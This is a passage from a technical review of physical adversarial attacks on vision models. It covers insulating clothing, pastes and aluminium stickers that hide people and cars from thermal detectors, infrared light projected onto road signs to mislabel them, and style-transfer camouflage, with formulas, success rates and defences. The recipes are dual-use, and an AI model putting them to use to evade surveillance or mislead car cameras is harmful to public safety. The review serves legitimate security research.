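Against a thermal camera, the attacker has only a few grey levels to work with: the bare surface, an insulating or reflective material that looks colder, and perhaps a heater that looks warmer. A heat pattern therefore depends mainly on the shape and position of a few uniform areas, whereas a printed patch can have a different colour at every point.

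### Bulbs and insulating clothing

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) presented what was, as far as they knew, the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. They first applied the method of Thys and colleagues to grey images. The resulting patch lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) by 75% in digital tests, but it was fine grey noise that they had no practical way to reproduce with heat.

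They then worked the other way round, from an object they could build to a pattern. The object was a hand-held board with small bulbs on it. Guesmi and colleagues class it with attacks that manipulate light, but against a thermal camera the bulbs work as heaters. Each one appears as a bright spot that fades outwards:

$$g(x,y) = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{(x-p_x)^2 + (y-p_y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

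Measurements of a real bulb fixed the brightness $s$ and the width $\sigma$ of each spot, so the optimisation could only move its centre, $(p_x, p_y)$. This reduced the number of values to optimise by a factor of nearly 1,000. The pattern still lowered AP by 64% on screen, compared with 30% for a blank board.

The physical board lowered AP by 34% and a blank board lowered it by 15%, so a good part of the effect may have come from just covering the body. The physical board also had to roughly face the camera.

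*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the board with clothing that has blocks of insulation on the outside. The blocks form a repeating black and white pattern that looks like a QR code. As with AdvTexture, the researchers optimised random crops of the pattern, here with simulated folds.

Each square in the pattern is either insulated or bare, with nothing in between, so there is no small change from which to compute a gradient. The researchers therefore gave each square a probability $\pi_1$ of being bare and $\pi_0 = 1 - \pi_1$ of being insulated, and approximated its brightness as

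$$\tilde{p} = \frac{e^{(g_1 + \log \pi_1)/\tau}}{e^{(g_0 + \log \pi_0)/\tau} + e^{(g_1 + \log \pi_1)/\tau}}$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are random noise and $\tau$ is a small constant. Without the noise, a probability of 0.6 and a $\tau$ of 0.1 give a brightness of 0.98, which is almost fully white but still changes smoothly with the probability. Once the optimisation is finished, every square above 0.5 stays bare and the rest get insulation.

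In the physical test, this clothing lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6%. Clothing insulated all over lowered it by only 22.8%, less than the 28.3% for a random pattern. Blocking body heat is therefore not enough to hide someone from the detector, perhaps because a uniformly dark torso still has the outline of a person.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues preferred insulation to low-emissivity materials because radiation is more sensitive to temperature than to emissivity. This is true for equal percentage changes, since radiation varies with the fourth power of temperature, but an attacker can change emissivity by a much larger percentage. Cooling a surface from 310 K to 300 K lowers its emission by 12%, while covering painted steel with aluminium lowers it by nearly 90%, although the metal's reflections make up for some of the loss. Later work on cars used this larger reduction.

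### Pastes and patches of a single grey

Bulbs and a coat covered in blocks look odd to passers-by. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses warming and cooling pastes that a person can wear under another garment. Each paste appears as a uniform block, so the attack can optimise only the size, shape and position of the blocks. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which tries many arrangements at once and moves each towards the best ones found so far. The method needs the detector's scores but not its gradients, whereas the bulb and clothing attacks needed full white-box access.

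In digital tests, four blocks lowered the AP of YOLOv5 from 94.8 to 43.0. Blocks much darker or brighter than the body worked best. Middle-grey blocks lowered AP only to about 65 because they blended into the body. Placement mattered most when the blocks were few or small. When six large blocks covered much of the person, the optimised arrangement succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a random arrangement without overlaps.

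In physical tests, the attack succeeded in 96% of cases at 1 metre and 97% at 2 metres, but in only 36% at 3 metres and 31% at 4 metres. The researchers attribute the drop to the camera, which had a resolution of 160 × 120 pixels and distorted the shapes. They had only 112 images, so the rate at each distance is based on a few dozen at most.

Wei, Yu and Huang, in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, allowed a freer outline. They write the attacked image as

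$$x_{adv} = x \odot (1 - M) + \hat{x} \odot M$$

where $x$ is the clean thermal image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 where insulation covers the body and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{x}$ is the nearly constant grey of the insulation. An ordinary patch attack optimises the content of a fixed square. This one fixes the content and optimises the mask.

With only the attack loss, the mask was a scatter of tiny dots that succeeded in every digital test but would be hard to make. Adding a term that rewards pixels with covered neighbours gathered the dots into one solid shape but lowered the success rate to 93.6%. Shape and location mattered about equally. The success rate was between 54% and 60% when only one of them was optimised, and zero when neither was.

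The paper reports a physical-world success rate of over 90%, but only two of its seven test conditions for pedestrians reached that level. The rate was 94.7% for a person standing indoors, facing the camera from 4 metres, and 92.0% when the camera was 10 degrees to either side. It fell to 83.4% at 30 degrees, 77.3% at 6 metres and 76.7% when the person sat down. In a separate test, the patch hid a vehicle in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8%. Zhu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* that this vehicle was a model car and that the method optimises a new pattern for each image.

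### Aluminium stickers on real cars

At CVPR in 2024, Zhu, Liu and colleagues presented what they describe as the first infrared attack tested on real cars. A real car is harder to simulate than a model car because the engine heats it unevenly. They therefore photographed a real car with a thermal camera while its engine was running, and pasted the photographs onto a 3D model to optimise the attack's stickers for views from all sides.

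The stickers are thin aluminium film, which changes the surface's emissivity instead of its temperature. The researchers give emissivities of about 0.1 for aluminium and about 0.8 for a car's surface. The program designs each sticker by reshaping a 3D object and using the outline of its shadow. Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that this gives the attack a larger space to search than drawing the outline directly. But a shadow is flat, so an unrestricted 2D search could produce all the same outlines, and the advantage of the 3D step must be that it makes good ones easier to find.

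With the engines running, the optimised stickers hid two real cars from Faster R-CNN in 91.5% of images. Random stickers did so in 6.2%, and cars without stickers went undetected in 0.7%. The gap between optimised and random patterns is much wider than in any of the physical tests on people. An hour after the engines stopped, the optimised stickers still hid the cars in 88.4% of images.

That last result is a little surprising, because if a car and its surroundings have the same temperature, the formula gives the same apparent temperature for any emissivity, and the stickers should disappear from the image. Outdoors, the metal may still have reflected a cold sky. That couldn't happen in an underground car park, but the reported rates combine images from both places, so they don't show whether the stickers worked on a cold car indoors.

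On the 3D model, the same stickers succeeded against six other detectors between 73% and 96% of the time. Some of these detectors were unreliable to begin with. YOLOv3 missed 25% of the unaltered cars and 50% of those with random stickers, so the design of the pattern accounts for less of the 87% success rate against it than of the 96% against Faster R-CNN.

### Clothing designed on a 3D body

The most recent of these attacks applies 3D modelling to people. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) optimised the position and rotation of small insulating squares on a simulated coat. They fixed the squares inside a real coat, where people can't see them but the thermal camera still records the cold areas they cause. Adding squares helped only up to a point, which fits the earlier finding about clothing insulated all over.

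The attack succeeded 81% of the time when a standing person's arms hung down, but 61% when the person crossed them over the pattern. Hot weather also weakens the attack, because above about 30 °C the insulated squares are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

The table compares the physical tests. The last column gives the result for a blank board, a random pattern or random stickers.

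| Attack | Detector | Tested on | Distance and angles | Result | Unoptimised control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | YOLOv3 | "Several people" | 3–15 m, up to 45° to either side | AP down 34.5% | AP down 14.9% |
| Insulating clothing, 2022 | YOLOv3 | 5 people | 3, 5 and 7 m, all round | AP down 64.6% | AP down 28.3% |
| HotCold Block, 2023 | YOLOv5 | People, number not given | 1–4 m, angles not given | 31–97% hidden | None |
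| Infrared patches, 2023 | YOLOv3 | Pedestrian, number not given | 4 and 6 m, up to 30° to either side | 77–95% hidden | None |
| Car stickers, 2024 | Faster R-CNN | 2 cars | Distances not given, all round | 91.5% hidden | 6.2% hidden |
| Clothing from a 3D model, 2026 | YOLOv9 | 8 people | 3, 5 and 7 m, all round | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors | 26.5% and 23.0% |

### How much the physical tests prove

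The two clothing studies and the work on car stickers provide the best evidence because they tested the target from all sides and included a random pattern. But the range was short in every case. Both kinds of clothing quickly lost their effect beyond 7 or 8 metres. The simulated car tests stopped at 8 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about 0.6 seconds. A driver-assistance system has to detect an obstacle much earlier than that, so these results are more relevant to a camera over a doorway than to one on a moving car or along a border fence.

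Rankings of the attacks are unreliable because an attack often does much worse when a rival group runs it. In the original digital tests, the bulb pattern and the insulating clothing reduced YOLOv3's AP to 36 and 12, respectively. When Wei, Wang and colleagues ran the same two attacks on YOLOv5, AP was 85 and 71. The infrared patches had a success rate of 93.6% in their designers' digital tests on people but only 15% on the 3D car that Zhu, Liu and colleagues used. The detector, the images or the target differed between these tests, and the patch method had to produce one pattern for all views of the car, which it was not designed to do. How well a heat pattern works seems to depend closely on the conditions it was designed for.

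Transfer between detectors is also uneven. A pattern designed only on YOLOv3 lowered the AP of Deformable DETR, a transformer, by 14% in the digital tests of the 2022 clothing. HotCold Block hid people from DETR only 4.5% of the time. In the 2026 study, designing a coat on three detectors at once gave better results. In physical tests, that coat hid people from YOLO11 63% of the time and from the transformer DINO 57% of the time, compared with 42% and 19% for the coat designed on YOLOv9 alone. DINO was not one of the three detectors, but Deformable DETR was, so the DINO result does not show transfer to a new type of model.

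All six studies attacked detectors that the researchers had trained, and ran their main tests on versions of the same public dataset of thermal street scenes. None tested a commercial product, such as a security camera with built-in person detection or a car's night-vision system. Road-sign research does include tests on cars, by Morgulis and colleagues and by Wang, Xie and colleagues, which showed that an attack's success rate on a research model can be a poor predictor of its success on a car.

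### Defences against flat patches

Many defences against printed patches work by detecting busy texture, which a block of uniform grey doesn't have. When Wei, Yu and Huang smoothed the images before detection, their attack's success rate fell only from 93.6% to 85.6%. PAD was one of the best defences against printed patches in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, but it reduced the success rate of the 2026 clothing by less than ten percentage points in digital tests.

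Adversarial training worked better, but how much better varied between studies. Wei, Wang and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on images with their HotCold Block patterns, and its AP under attack was then 91.6, almost as high as on clean images. Similar training lowered the success rate of the infrared patches to 64.6%, and that of the 2026 clothing only from 86.4% to 75.1%. For the clothing, one training image in ten contained the attack, because a larger share reduced AP on clean images by more than 10%. HotCold Block may be easier to learn, since all its patterns consist of a few plain blocks.

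### Visible and thermal cameras together

Adding an ordinary camera is an obvious countermeasure. The 2026 coat looks normal in visible light, so an ordinary detector should find its wearer by day. A printed patch has the opposite weakness because it hardly appears in the thermal image. But using both cameras doesn't help much when conditions disable one of them. On an unlit road at night, for example, the system depends almost entirely on the thermal camera.

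The protection a second camera adds also depends on how the system combines the two detectors. Suppose an attacker's clothing hides them from the ordinary detector 70% of the time and from the thermal detector 80% of the time, independently. If either detector can raise the alarm, the attacker escapes 56% of the time, when both fail. If both must detect the attacker to raise the alarm, the attacker escapes 94% of the time, more often than with either camera alone. An operator may well choose the second rule to avoid false alarms.

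Some attacks target both visible-light and infrared cameras with one object. *CDUPatch* (2025) optimises a coloured patch for visible images and uses a trained model to predict how the same colours will look in infrared. Colour can affect temperature, presumably because dark areas absorb more sunlight. If the patch works this way, its infrared pattern should fade in the shade or after dark. *MEC-Patch* (2026) instead relies on the emissivity of different materials, which doesn't require sunlight.

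Having to fool both cameras restricts the pattern, which may weaken it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested an earlier cross-modal design, the "unified adversarial patch" from 2023, on their thermal car model. The patch hid the car from Faster R-CNN 20% of the time, hardly better than the 18% for random shapes. As with the infrared patches, the test may have been unfair because the method normally optimises a pattern for each image.

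Many systems feed visible and infrared images into one network, which merges their features before detecting objects. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026) argues that this creates a new weakness, because the network relies on an object appearing in the same place in both images. Most cross-modal patches change how an object looks but not where it appears. The paper's attack, CamoShift, uses a visible patch that blends into the object and also shifts the infrared evidence away from the object's visible position. The paper describes current fusion networks as highly vulnerable to such misalignment.

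The practical risk depends on whether an attacker can move an object's apparent heat, which is simple in an image file but much harder on a solid object. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat fusion alone as a defence. Two separate detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, give clearer protection but also raise more false alarms.

### The missing comparison with classifiers

All the physical attacks above target detectors. Wei, Yu and Huang mention two earlier attacks that changed infrared images digitally, and describe both as attacks on detection, one of them ship detection. None of the six studies tests a thermal image classifier or cites an attack on one, but such attacks may exist, because the studies review work on detection. Thermal classifiers are also unlikely to be immune. Projected gradient descent works on any network whose gradients the attacker can compute,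 and the network processes a thermal image as a greyscale image.

The comparison between detectors and classifiers is therefore one-sided for heat patterns. Researchers tested the same road-sign stickers on both kinds of model and got sharply different results. Without a similar pair of tests for thermal cameras, it's impossible to say whether the 2026 coat would fool a classifier given a cropped thermal image of its wearer. For security, this gap matters less than the lack of tests on commercial products, because thermal cameras are mostly used to detect people and vehicles in a scene.

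## Infrared light against ordinary cameras

Infrared attacks also target ordinary cameras, such as those a car uses to read road signs. The attacker shines near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red in the spectrum, rather than attaching a material or heater to the target, as most attacks on thermal cameras do.

### Why a camera records light that people can't see

The silicon in an image sensor responds to near-infrared light as well as visible light. To record colour, the sensor has a tiny red, green or blue filter over each pixel, and these filters let some infrared through. The camera records this infrared as a false colour, usually purple or magenta. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) that commercial cameras typically have a separate filter that blocks infrared, so that their colours match what people see. Some car cameras lack this filter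 because the extra light helps them at night.

Manufacturers seldom say which cameras have the filter. Some of the best evidence comes from *I Can See the Light* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), which tested an infrared attack called ICSL on a Tesla Model 3. The car reacted to infrared lamps, so any filter on its cameras didn't block enough of the light. Seven of the 200 people the researchers surveyed could also see the near-infrared light closest to red.

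### Lighting the camera or lighting the sign

In ICSL, the lamps shine directly into the camera. When the researchers built some into a model traffic light that looked unlit to people, the Tesla displayed a red light from up to about 10 metres away. In another test, they blinded two of the car's three front cameras and shone several lamps at the third. The car then displayed two vehicles and a pedestrian, although only one vehicle was ahead. When they blinded all three cameras, the car warned the driver.

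They also placed blinking lamps around a car park and drove a Lincoln test vehicle through it. Its mapping software confused the identical lamps with one another and lost track of the vehicle's position.

These tests used lamps that resembled a red light or a car's rear lights, not a pattern optimised against a model. They show that infrared light can affect a production car, but give little evidence of how well an adversarial pattern would work.

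A lamp that shines into a car's camera has to stay in the camera's view as the car moves. Later attacks avoid this problem by lighting the road sign, which stays still. Sato and colleagues used a laser to put a round spot on the sign. They optimised the spot's position, size and brightness on simulated images, using expectation over transformation. In outdoor tests with a stationary camera, the spots covered 7% to 17% of the sign. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label or missed sign counted as a success.

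A single spot gives the attacker little control over which wrong label the model outputs. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected a pattern instead in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. An infrared lamp shines through a transparent film printed with dark squares, which cast infrared shadows on the sign. In the camera's image, the shadowed areas look normal and the rest of the sign has a reddish tint.

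### Designing the infrared pattern

Zimmer and colleagues assume that the camera has no infrared filter and that the car relies on cameras alone. The attack is black-box but needs the model's scores. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead watch the dashboard of a similar car, although that would reveal only the chosen label.

They first photographed signs with and without infrared light to learn how it changes the colours. Outside the squares, they model the change as

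$$x'_c = x_c + \rho_c \, x_{red}$$

where $x_c$ is the original value of colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), $x_{red}$ is the original red value, and $\rho_c$ measures how strongly the infrared light affects that channel. The effect is largest on red. It shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp adds the same amount of light to a scene that already has more. For example, if $\rho_{red}$ is 0.8 at dusk and 0.1 by day, a red value of 100 rises to 180 at dusk but only to 110 by day.

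The program starts with randomly placed squares. In each round it moves some of them and keeps the new arrangement only if it lowers the loss. To make a classifier choose the label $t$, the loss is

$$L_{adv} = \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')$$

where $f_i$ is the score for label $i$. The loss is negative once $t$ has the highest score. To hide a sign from a detector, the program lowers the highest score until it falls below the detection threshold, much as in the sticker attacks on YOLOv2. Hiding is the easier goal of the two. Lowering a "stop" score from 0.9 to 0.2 is enough to hide the sign if the threshold is 0.25 and no other score is higher. A targeted attack on a classifier must also make one particular wrong label beat all the others.

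The squares can be arranged in many ways, which helps the attack. Zimmer and colleagues adapted two attacks designed for thermal cameras, HotCold Block and the infrared patches, to the same task. HotCold Block produced a wrong label for 83% of German signs and the infrared patches for 75%, compared with 95% for the squares.

### Detectors and classifiers under the same light

The table shows how often the attack succeeded in digital tests as the simulated surroundings got brighter. Lux measures the visible light that falls on the sign. The classifiers received cropped signs, while the detectors received whole scenes.

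| Light on the sign (lux) | German classifier: stop sign labelled as a speed limit | American classifier: stop sign labelled as a speed limit | German classifier: any wrong label | YOLOv8: sign hidden | Faster R-CNN: sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 57% | 91% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 15% | 59% | 68% | 95% | 92% |
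| 5,000 | 1% | 26% | 29% | 85% | 56% |

The detectors look more vulnerable than the classifiers, but the researchers tested the detectors only for hiding and the classifiers only for mislabelling. The models also had different training data. YOLOv8 was not very accurate even without an attack, with an mAP of 65 at an overlap of 0.5, but Faster R-CNN scored 91 and was almost as easy to attack in dim light.

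In a separate digital test, randomly placed squares hid signs from YOLOv8 in 67% of cases and made the German classifier mislabel them in 45%. Optimising the patterns raised these rates to 98% and 91%. Much of the attack's effect on the detector may therefore come from the unusual lighting rather than the exact pattern.

The laser attack allows a closer comparison of detectors and classifiers because Sato and colleagues defined success the same way for both. In the main indoor test, the optimised spot fooled every detector and classifier in every trial. On stop signs, a randomly placed spot never affected two detectors or one of the two classifiers, and it fooled the other classifier in 20% of trials. But on speed-limit signs, a random spot fooled one version of Faster R-CNN every time. That detector had an mAP of only 18 on unaltered images, so its failure is weak evidence about the attack.

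Larger differences appeared when the camera moved. A spot designed for a stop sign 6 metres away worked on Faster R-CNN at all four distances tested, from 4 to 7 metres, but on YOLOv3 only at 6 metres. Spots designed on Faster R-CNN transferred to YOLOv3 in 20% of trials, while those designed on YOLOv3 always transferred to Faster R-CNN. Sato and colleagues suggest that YOLO benefits from using features of the whole image, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of training data. This YOLOv3 was trained on COCO, where the stop sign is the only road sign, while Faster R-CNN had learned many similar signs that it could confuse.

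Transfer also matters for the 2026 attack, because few attackers could query a car's own model. Patterns designed on one classifier made another output a wrong label in 56% to 77% of cases, compared with at least 95% on the original model. Between the two detectors, the hiding attack transferred about 93% of the time. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to interact with the car's classifier. However, their transfer tests covered only hiding and arbitrary wrong labels, so they don't show whether a pattern can produce a chosen label on an unknown model.

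### Daylight, distance and speed

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns for each goal. The first two rows of the table give the share of patterns that worked on a stationary camera, and the last two give the share of video frames in which the attack worked as a car drove past.

| Test | Lower speed limit | Higher speed limit | Stop sign labelled as a speed limit | Any wrong label | Hidden from the detector |
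|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, stationary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors, stationary | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 km/h | 99% | 94% | 96% | 85% | 80% |
| 30 km/h | 98% | 90% | 85% | 84% | 86% |

Unlike most printed patches, the infrared patterns often worked better in physical tests than in digital ones. One reason may be that the simulation understated the attack's success rate. The digital attack succeeded every time on photographs of real signs under real infrared light, but only 88% to 94% of the time with simulated light. The physical tests also used only one pair of labels for each goal and allowed a longer search, which may have raised their success rate. In a separate outdoor test, the attack changed a yield sign to a priority-road sign in only 70% of trials.

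The main limit is daylight. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, as did the daytime tests by Sato and colleagues. That is roughly the light of a dull day, while direct sunlight is typically above 30,000 lux. In the digital tests, targeted attacks on the German classifier had almost stopped working by 5,000 lux. Sato and colleagues accept that their attack probably wouldn't work in strong sunshine without a more hazardous laser. Headlights, by contrast, made no significant difference to the 2026 attack from 4 to 9 metres, which the researchers attribute to rules that limit how much light headlights can cast at sign height.

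The sign's colour also matters, because the laser's purple spot stands out less on a red stop sign than on a white speed-limit sign. A spot designed for a stop sign in dim indoor light lost most of its effect above 230 lux, while one for a speed-limit sign worked at every level tested, up to 300 lux.

Both groups tested only short distances and low speeds. Zimmer and colleagues started their drives 30 metres from the sign, which a car covers in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h. Sato and colleagues started at 12 metres and drove at up to 13 km/h. Their attack fooled the classifiers in at least 80% of frames, but in tests with a stationary camera, shifting its position half a metre to the side sometimes reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. The attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign and failed beyond that.

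The hiding results are less threatening because a car that stores detected signs may need to detect each one only briefly. At 10 km/h, the detector still found the sign in about one frame in five. The targeted attack, which made the detector report a lower speed limit, is more worrying because it worked in almost every frame. Zimmer and colleagues argue that such consistent errors would also get past defences that look for sudden changes between frames, but they didn't test any.

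### Which cameras were vulnerable

The Tesla in the ICSL study is the only commercially sold car in these three sets of experiments, and the researchers didn't test how it reads road signs. Zimmer and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter for most of their tests. They also tried ten patterns on a Leopard Imaging camera with an OnSemi sensor, and nine worked. Sato and colleagues used the same sensor model, which they say is part of an automotive camera used by Baidu's Apollo driving platform. They also tested a Raspberry Pi camera, a Microsoft webcam and a second automotive camera with its infrared filter removed.

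Some cameras made for cars, like that last one, do have the filter. Zimmer and colleagues reported their attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi but tested only public models, so the success rates don't apply directly to those companies' products.

### Filters and software defences

Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that an infrared filter would remove the pattern from the image completely, but they reject it as a general solution because of its cost and because cameras need infrared light to work well in the dark. Sato and colleagues recommend that manufacturers either fit filters or use another defence.

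Cost is not a very convincing reason to leave out an infrared filter. Wang and colleagues estimated that one would add 10% to 15% to the price of each car camera, but ordinary cameras already include one. The loss of night vision is a better reason, especially since the attack also works best in the dark. A car with several front cameras could have a filter on just one and compare its images with those from the others. Infrared-blocking film on the signs is less promising because it made them harder to recognise in ordinary light.

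The software defences tend to depend on the light source. The ICSL researchers proposed looking for reflections, because their camera recorded visible light reflected from a wall but not reflected infrared. This check would not catch the later attacks, which work because signs reflect enough infrared for the camera to record. Sato and colleagues look for speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light makes on a rough surface. In a small test, this caught 96% of attacks by day with 2.7% false alarms, and 92% at night with 6.7%. The 2026 attack uses a lamp that doesn't produce strong speckle, so this defence would probably miss it.

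PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, covers different parts of an image and checks whether the label stays the same. This works poorly for road signs because covering one digit can turn one speed limit into another. In a digital test, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 29% of unaltered speed-limit signs with one classifier and 21% with another.

Zimmer and colleagues tested three general defences on the German classifier. Two kinds of image smoothing reduced the digital attack's success rate from 95% to 68% and 62%, and adversarial training reduced it to 63%. Their own defence uses a segmentation model to count the shapes on a sign and rejects the image if there are too many. Only 2% of attacks got past it in photographs from a stationary camera, but 25% did in images from a moving car.

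Even the 25% may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the limit on the number of shapes using the same images they tested the defence on. They also chose different limits for a stationary camera (22) and a moving one (9). They didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and uses fewer squares. In their digital tests at 2,000 lux, patterns with at most 16 squares, instead of the usual 192, still hid signs from YOLOv8 98% of the time.

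## Style-based attacks that imitate a natural look

Unlike infrared light, a style-based attack is visible to people, so its pattern has to look ordinary, like rust on a road sign or a dog printed on a T-shirt. Its threat model includes a human observer, such as a driver, passer-by or road worker, who may notice the pattern but must not become suspicious.

Cameras often fail to record the faint changes that a whole-image digital attack makes, so a physical attack needs large changes that don't look suspicious. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, present AdvCam, an attack on image classifiers that disguises these changes as natural wear or decoration. Surveys file AdvCam under several headings, but its method comes from style transfer.

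### Neural style transfer

Neural style transfer redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another. It relies on a finding by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge that a program can separate content from style in the internal features of a convolutional network. The feature maps represent the content, and the Gram matrix, which *AntiStyler* also uses to find ordinary patches, represents the style.

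Suppose one feature responds to brown and another to rough grain, and the image has only four positions. Their entry in the matrix is found by multiplying their strengths at each position and adding the results. In a picture of rust, both features have a strength of 1 at the first and third positions and 0 elsewhere, so the entry is 2. If the rust moves to the second and fourth positions, the entry is still 2. A picture with smooth brown at two positions and rough grey at the other two has an entry of 0. The matrix therefore records that brown and roughness occur together, but not where. An attacker can choose among many arrangements of rust that match the style equally well, and some of them may fool the classifier.

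### AdvCam's loss

The attacker chooses a photograph $x$ of the target, a region of it to change, and a style image $x^s$, such as a picture of rust. The program then looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The style loss compares Gram matrices $G$ across the layers $l$ of a network, where $F_l$ stands for the features in layer $l$:

$$L_s = \sum_{l} \lVert G(F_l(x^s)) - G(F_l(x')) \rVert_2^2$$

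Duan and colleagues measure style with all the convolutional layers of a network, because different layers capture different aspects of style. The network can be any public model and doesn't have to be the target.

The content loss compares the features themselves, so position matters:

$$L_c = \sum_{l} \lVert F_l(x) - F_l(x') \rVert_2^2$$

The content loss uses only the deeper layers, which respond to objects more than to fine detail, so it keeps a stop sign recognisable under the rust. An attacker who changes only a blank wall can omit this loss. The smoothness loss $L_m$ is a total variation term like the one used for printed patches.

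The adversarial loss for a chosen wrong label $t$ is

$$L_{adv} = -\log p_t(x') + \log p_y(x')$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label. If the classifier gives the true label 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01, the loss is 4.5. If the probabilities change to 0.05 and 0.90, it falls to −2.9. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and looking natural. In several experiments, the researchers raised it in steps until the attack succeeded.

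For printed attacks, the program also simulates rotation, resizing, colour shifts and different backgrounds. AdvCam's formula minimises the loss under the worst of these conditions, rather than the average loss as in expectation over transformation.

### Choosing the region and the style

The attacker picks both the region and the style by hand. After each step, a mask restores every pixel outside the region. The region doesn't have to include the target object. In one digital example, Duan and colleagues changed only the price tag beside a revolver, and the classifier labelled the picture "toilet tissue". In another, they altered posters on a wall, and the classifier labelled a parked minivan "traffic light".

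Like the toaster sticker, these examples depend on the classifier giving one label to the whole picture, so the posters might only add a second box to a detector's output. Duan and colleagues left testing on a detector for future work.

The mask also distinguishes AdvCam from digital attacks that change the colour or texture of an entire image, including the sky and road around a sign. An attacker can't physically recolour the whole scene, although a tinted lens might have a similar effect. AdvCam keeps its changes inside a region that the attacker can print and put in place.

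### How well AdvCam worked

Duan and colleagues designed AdvCam on one VGG-19 classifier and tested it on another VGG-19 trained separately on the same dataset, ImageNet. They call this grey-box, although two of the surveys list AdvCam as white-box. It is an easy test of transfer because the two models share an architecture and training data.

In a digital test on 2,000 images, a larger region raised the success rate by up to 40% and a larger $\lambda$ by up to 20%. In another test, the goal was to make a classifier give 150 images a chosen wrong label. AdvCam succeeded on 122 of them (81%), projected gradient descent (PGD) on 132, and the sticker attack by Brown and colleagues on 101. The sticker covered a smaller area because it was a circle inside the region that the other two attacks could change.

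Duan and colleagues asked 130 people recruited online to label each successful image as "natural and realistic" or not. The participants labelled AdvCam's images natural and realistic 80.7% of the time, PGD's 77.3% and the stickers 19.0%. The gap between AdvCam and PGD is small enough to be chance, and Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, which is still a good result for an attack with no limit on the size of its changes.

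But the study has two weaknesses. It included no unaltered photographs, so we don't know how often those would have passed. The style image also came from the same category as the target, so a backpack took on the look of another backpack. Such a change is probably easier to disguise than rust on a sign, which is the kind of use the paper advertises.

For the physical tests, the researchers printed the patterns on paper and photographed them from various angles and distances. A pattern disguised as tree bark made the classifier predict "street sign". A Pikachu logo on a sports jersey made it predict "Irish terrier", while PGD failed on the jersey at every strength tested. Three kinds of stain made it classify a street sign as a barbershop.

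The paper shows photographs of successful attacks but gives no physical success rate, so the tests show that such attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. The researchers also warn of danger to self-driving cars, but they tested a general classifier whose labels included "street sign" and "barbershop", not a model trained to read road signs.

### Style transfer onto patches and vehicles

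An attacker can adapt style transfer to detectors by replacing only the adversarial loss. In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use it to make a patch look like rust. AdvCam requires the attacker to choose the region, but here an attention technique finds the part of the object where a change would affect the detector most. This allows a smaller patch, and a preset size limit controls the balance between attack strength and naturalness. The experiments include digital and physical tests with COCO and tests on NWPU VHR-10, a dataset of aerial images.

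*Background attack based on visual concealment for remote sensing* changes the ground around an object instead of marking the object itself. It therefore doesn't need a disguise that suits the object, such as rust, which is plausible on a ship or a storage tank but not on an aircraft. One part of its loss matches the style of the local background, and another keeps the whole background similar to the original. The method resembles AdvCam's posters but targets a detector.

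A style loss can also shape the texture of a whole car. Like other camouflage attacks, the program renders the car from many positions, but it also makes the texture resemble a picture of a desert or a jungle. In simulated tests from 2024, the style term weakened the attack on all three detectors used to check its effect. A texture optimized with the style term alone still caused most of the drop in detection performance. As with the ordinary camouflage in the ACTIVE experiments, much of the effect came from the car's unusual appearance.

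### Searching among generated pictures

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. A GAN contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones, and the generator improves until the difference is hard to find.

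The attack leaves the trained generator unchanged and optimises the list of numbers, known as the latent vector $z$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; L_{det}(G(z)) + 0.1\,L_{tv}(G(z))$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated picture, not a Gram matrix. The program pastes this picture onto people in photographs. $L_{det}$ is the highest product of objectness and "person" score in each image, averaged over the images. The loss also includes the usual smoothness term. The researchers set the generator to produce dogs, so the search considers only generated pictures of dogs as patches.

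This leaves the attacker far fewer values to adjust. A colour patch of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, but this generator's latent vector has only 120. The attack also limits how far each latent value may move from zero, because the generator was trained on values that cluster there. However, the default limit is 50, and values beyond 3 are rare in training, so the generator itself probably does more than the limit to keep the patches natural.

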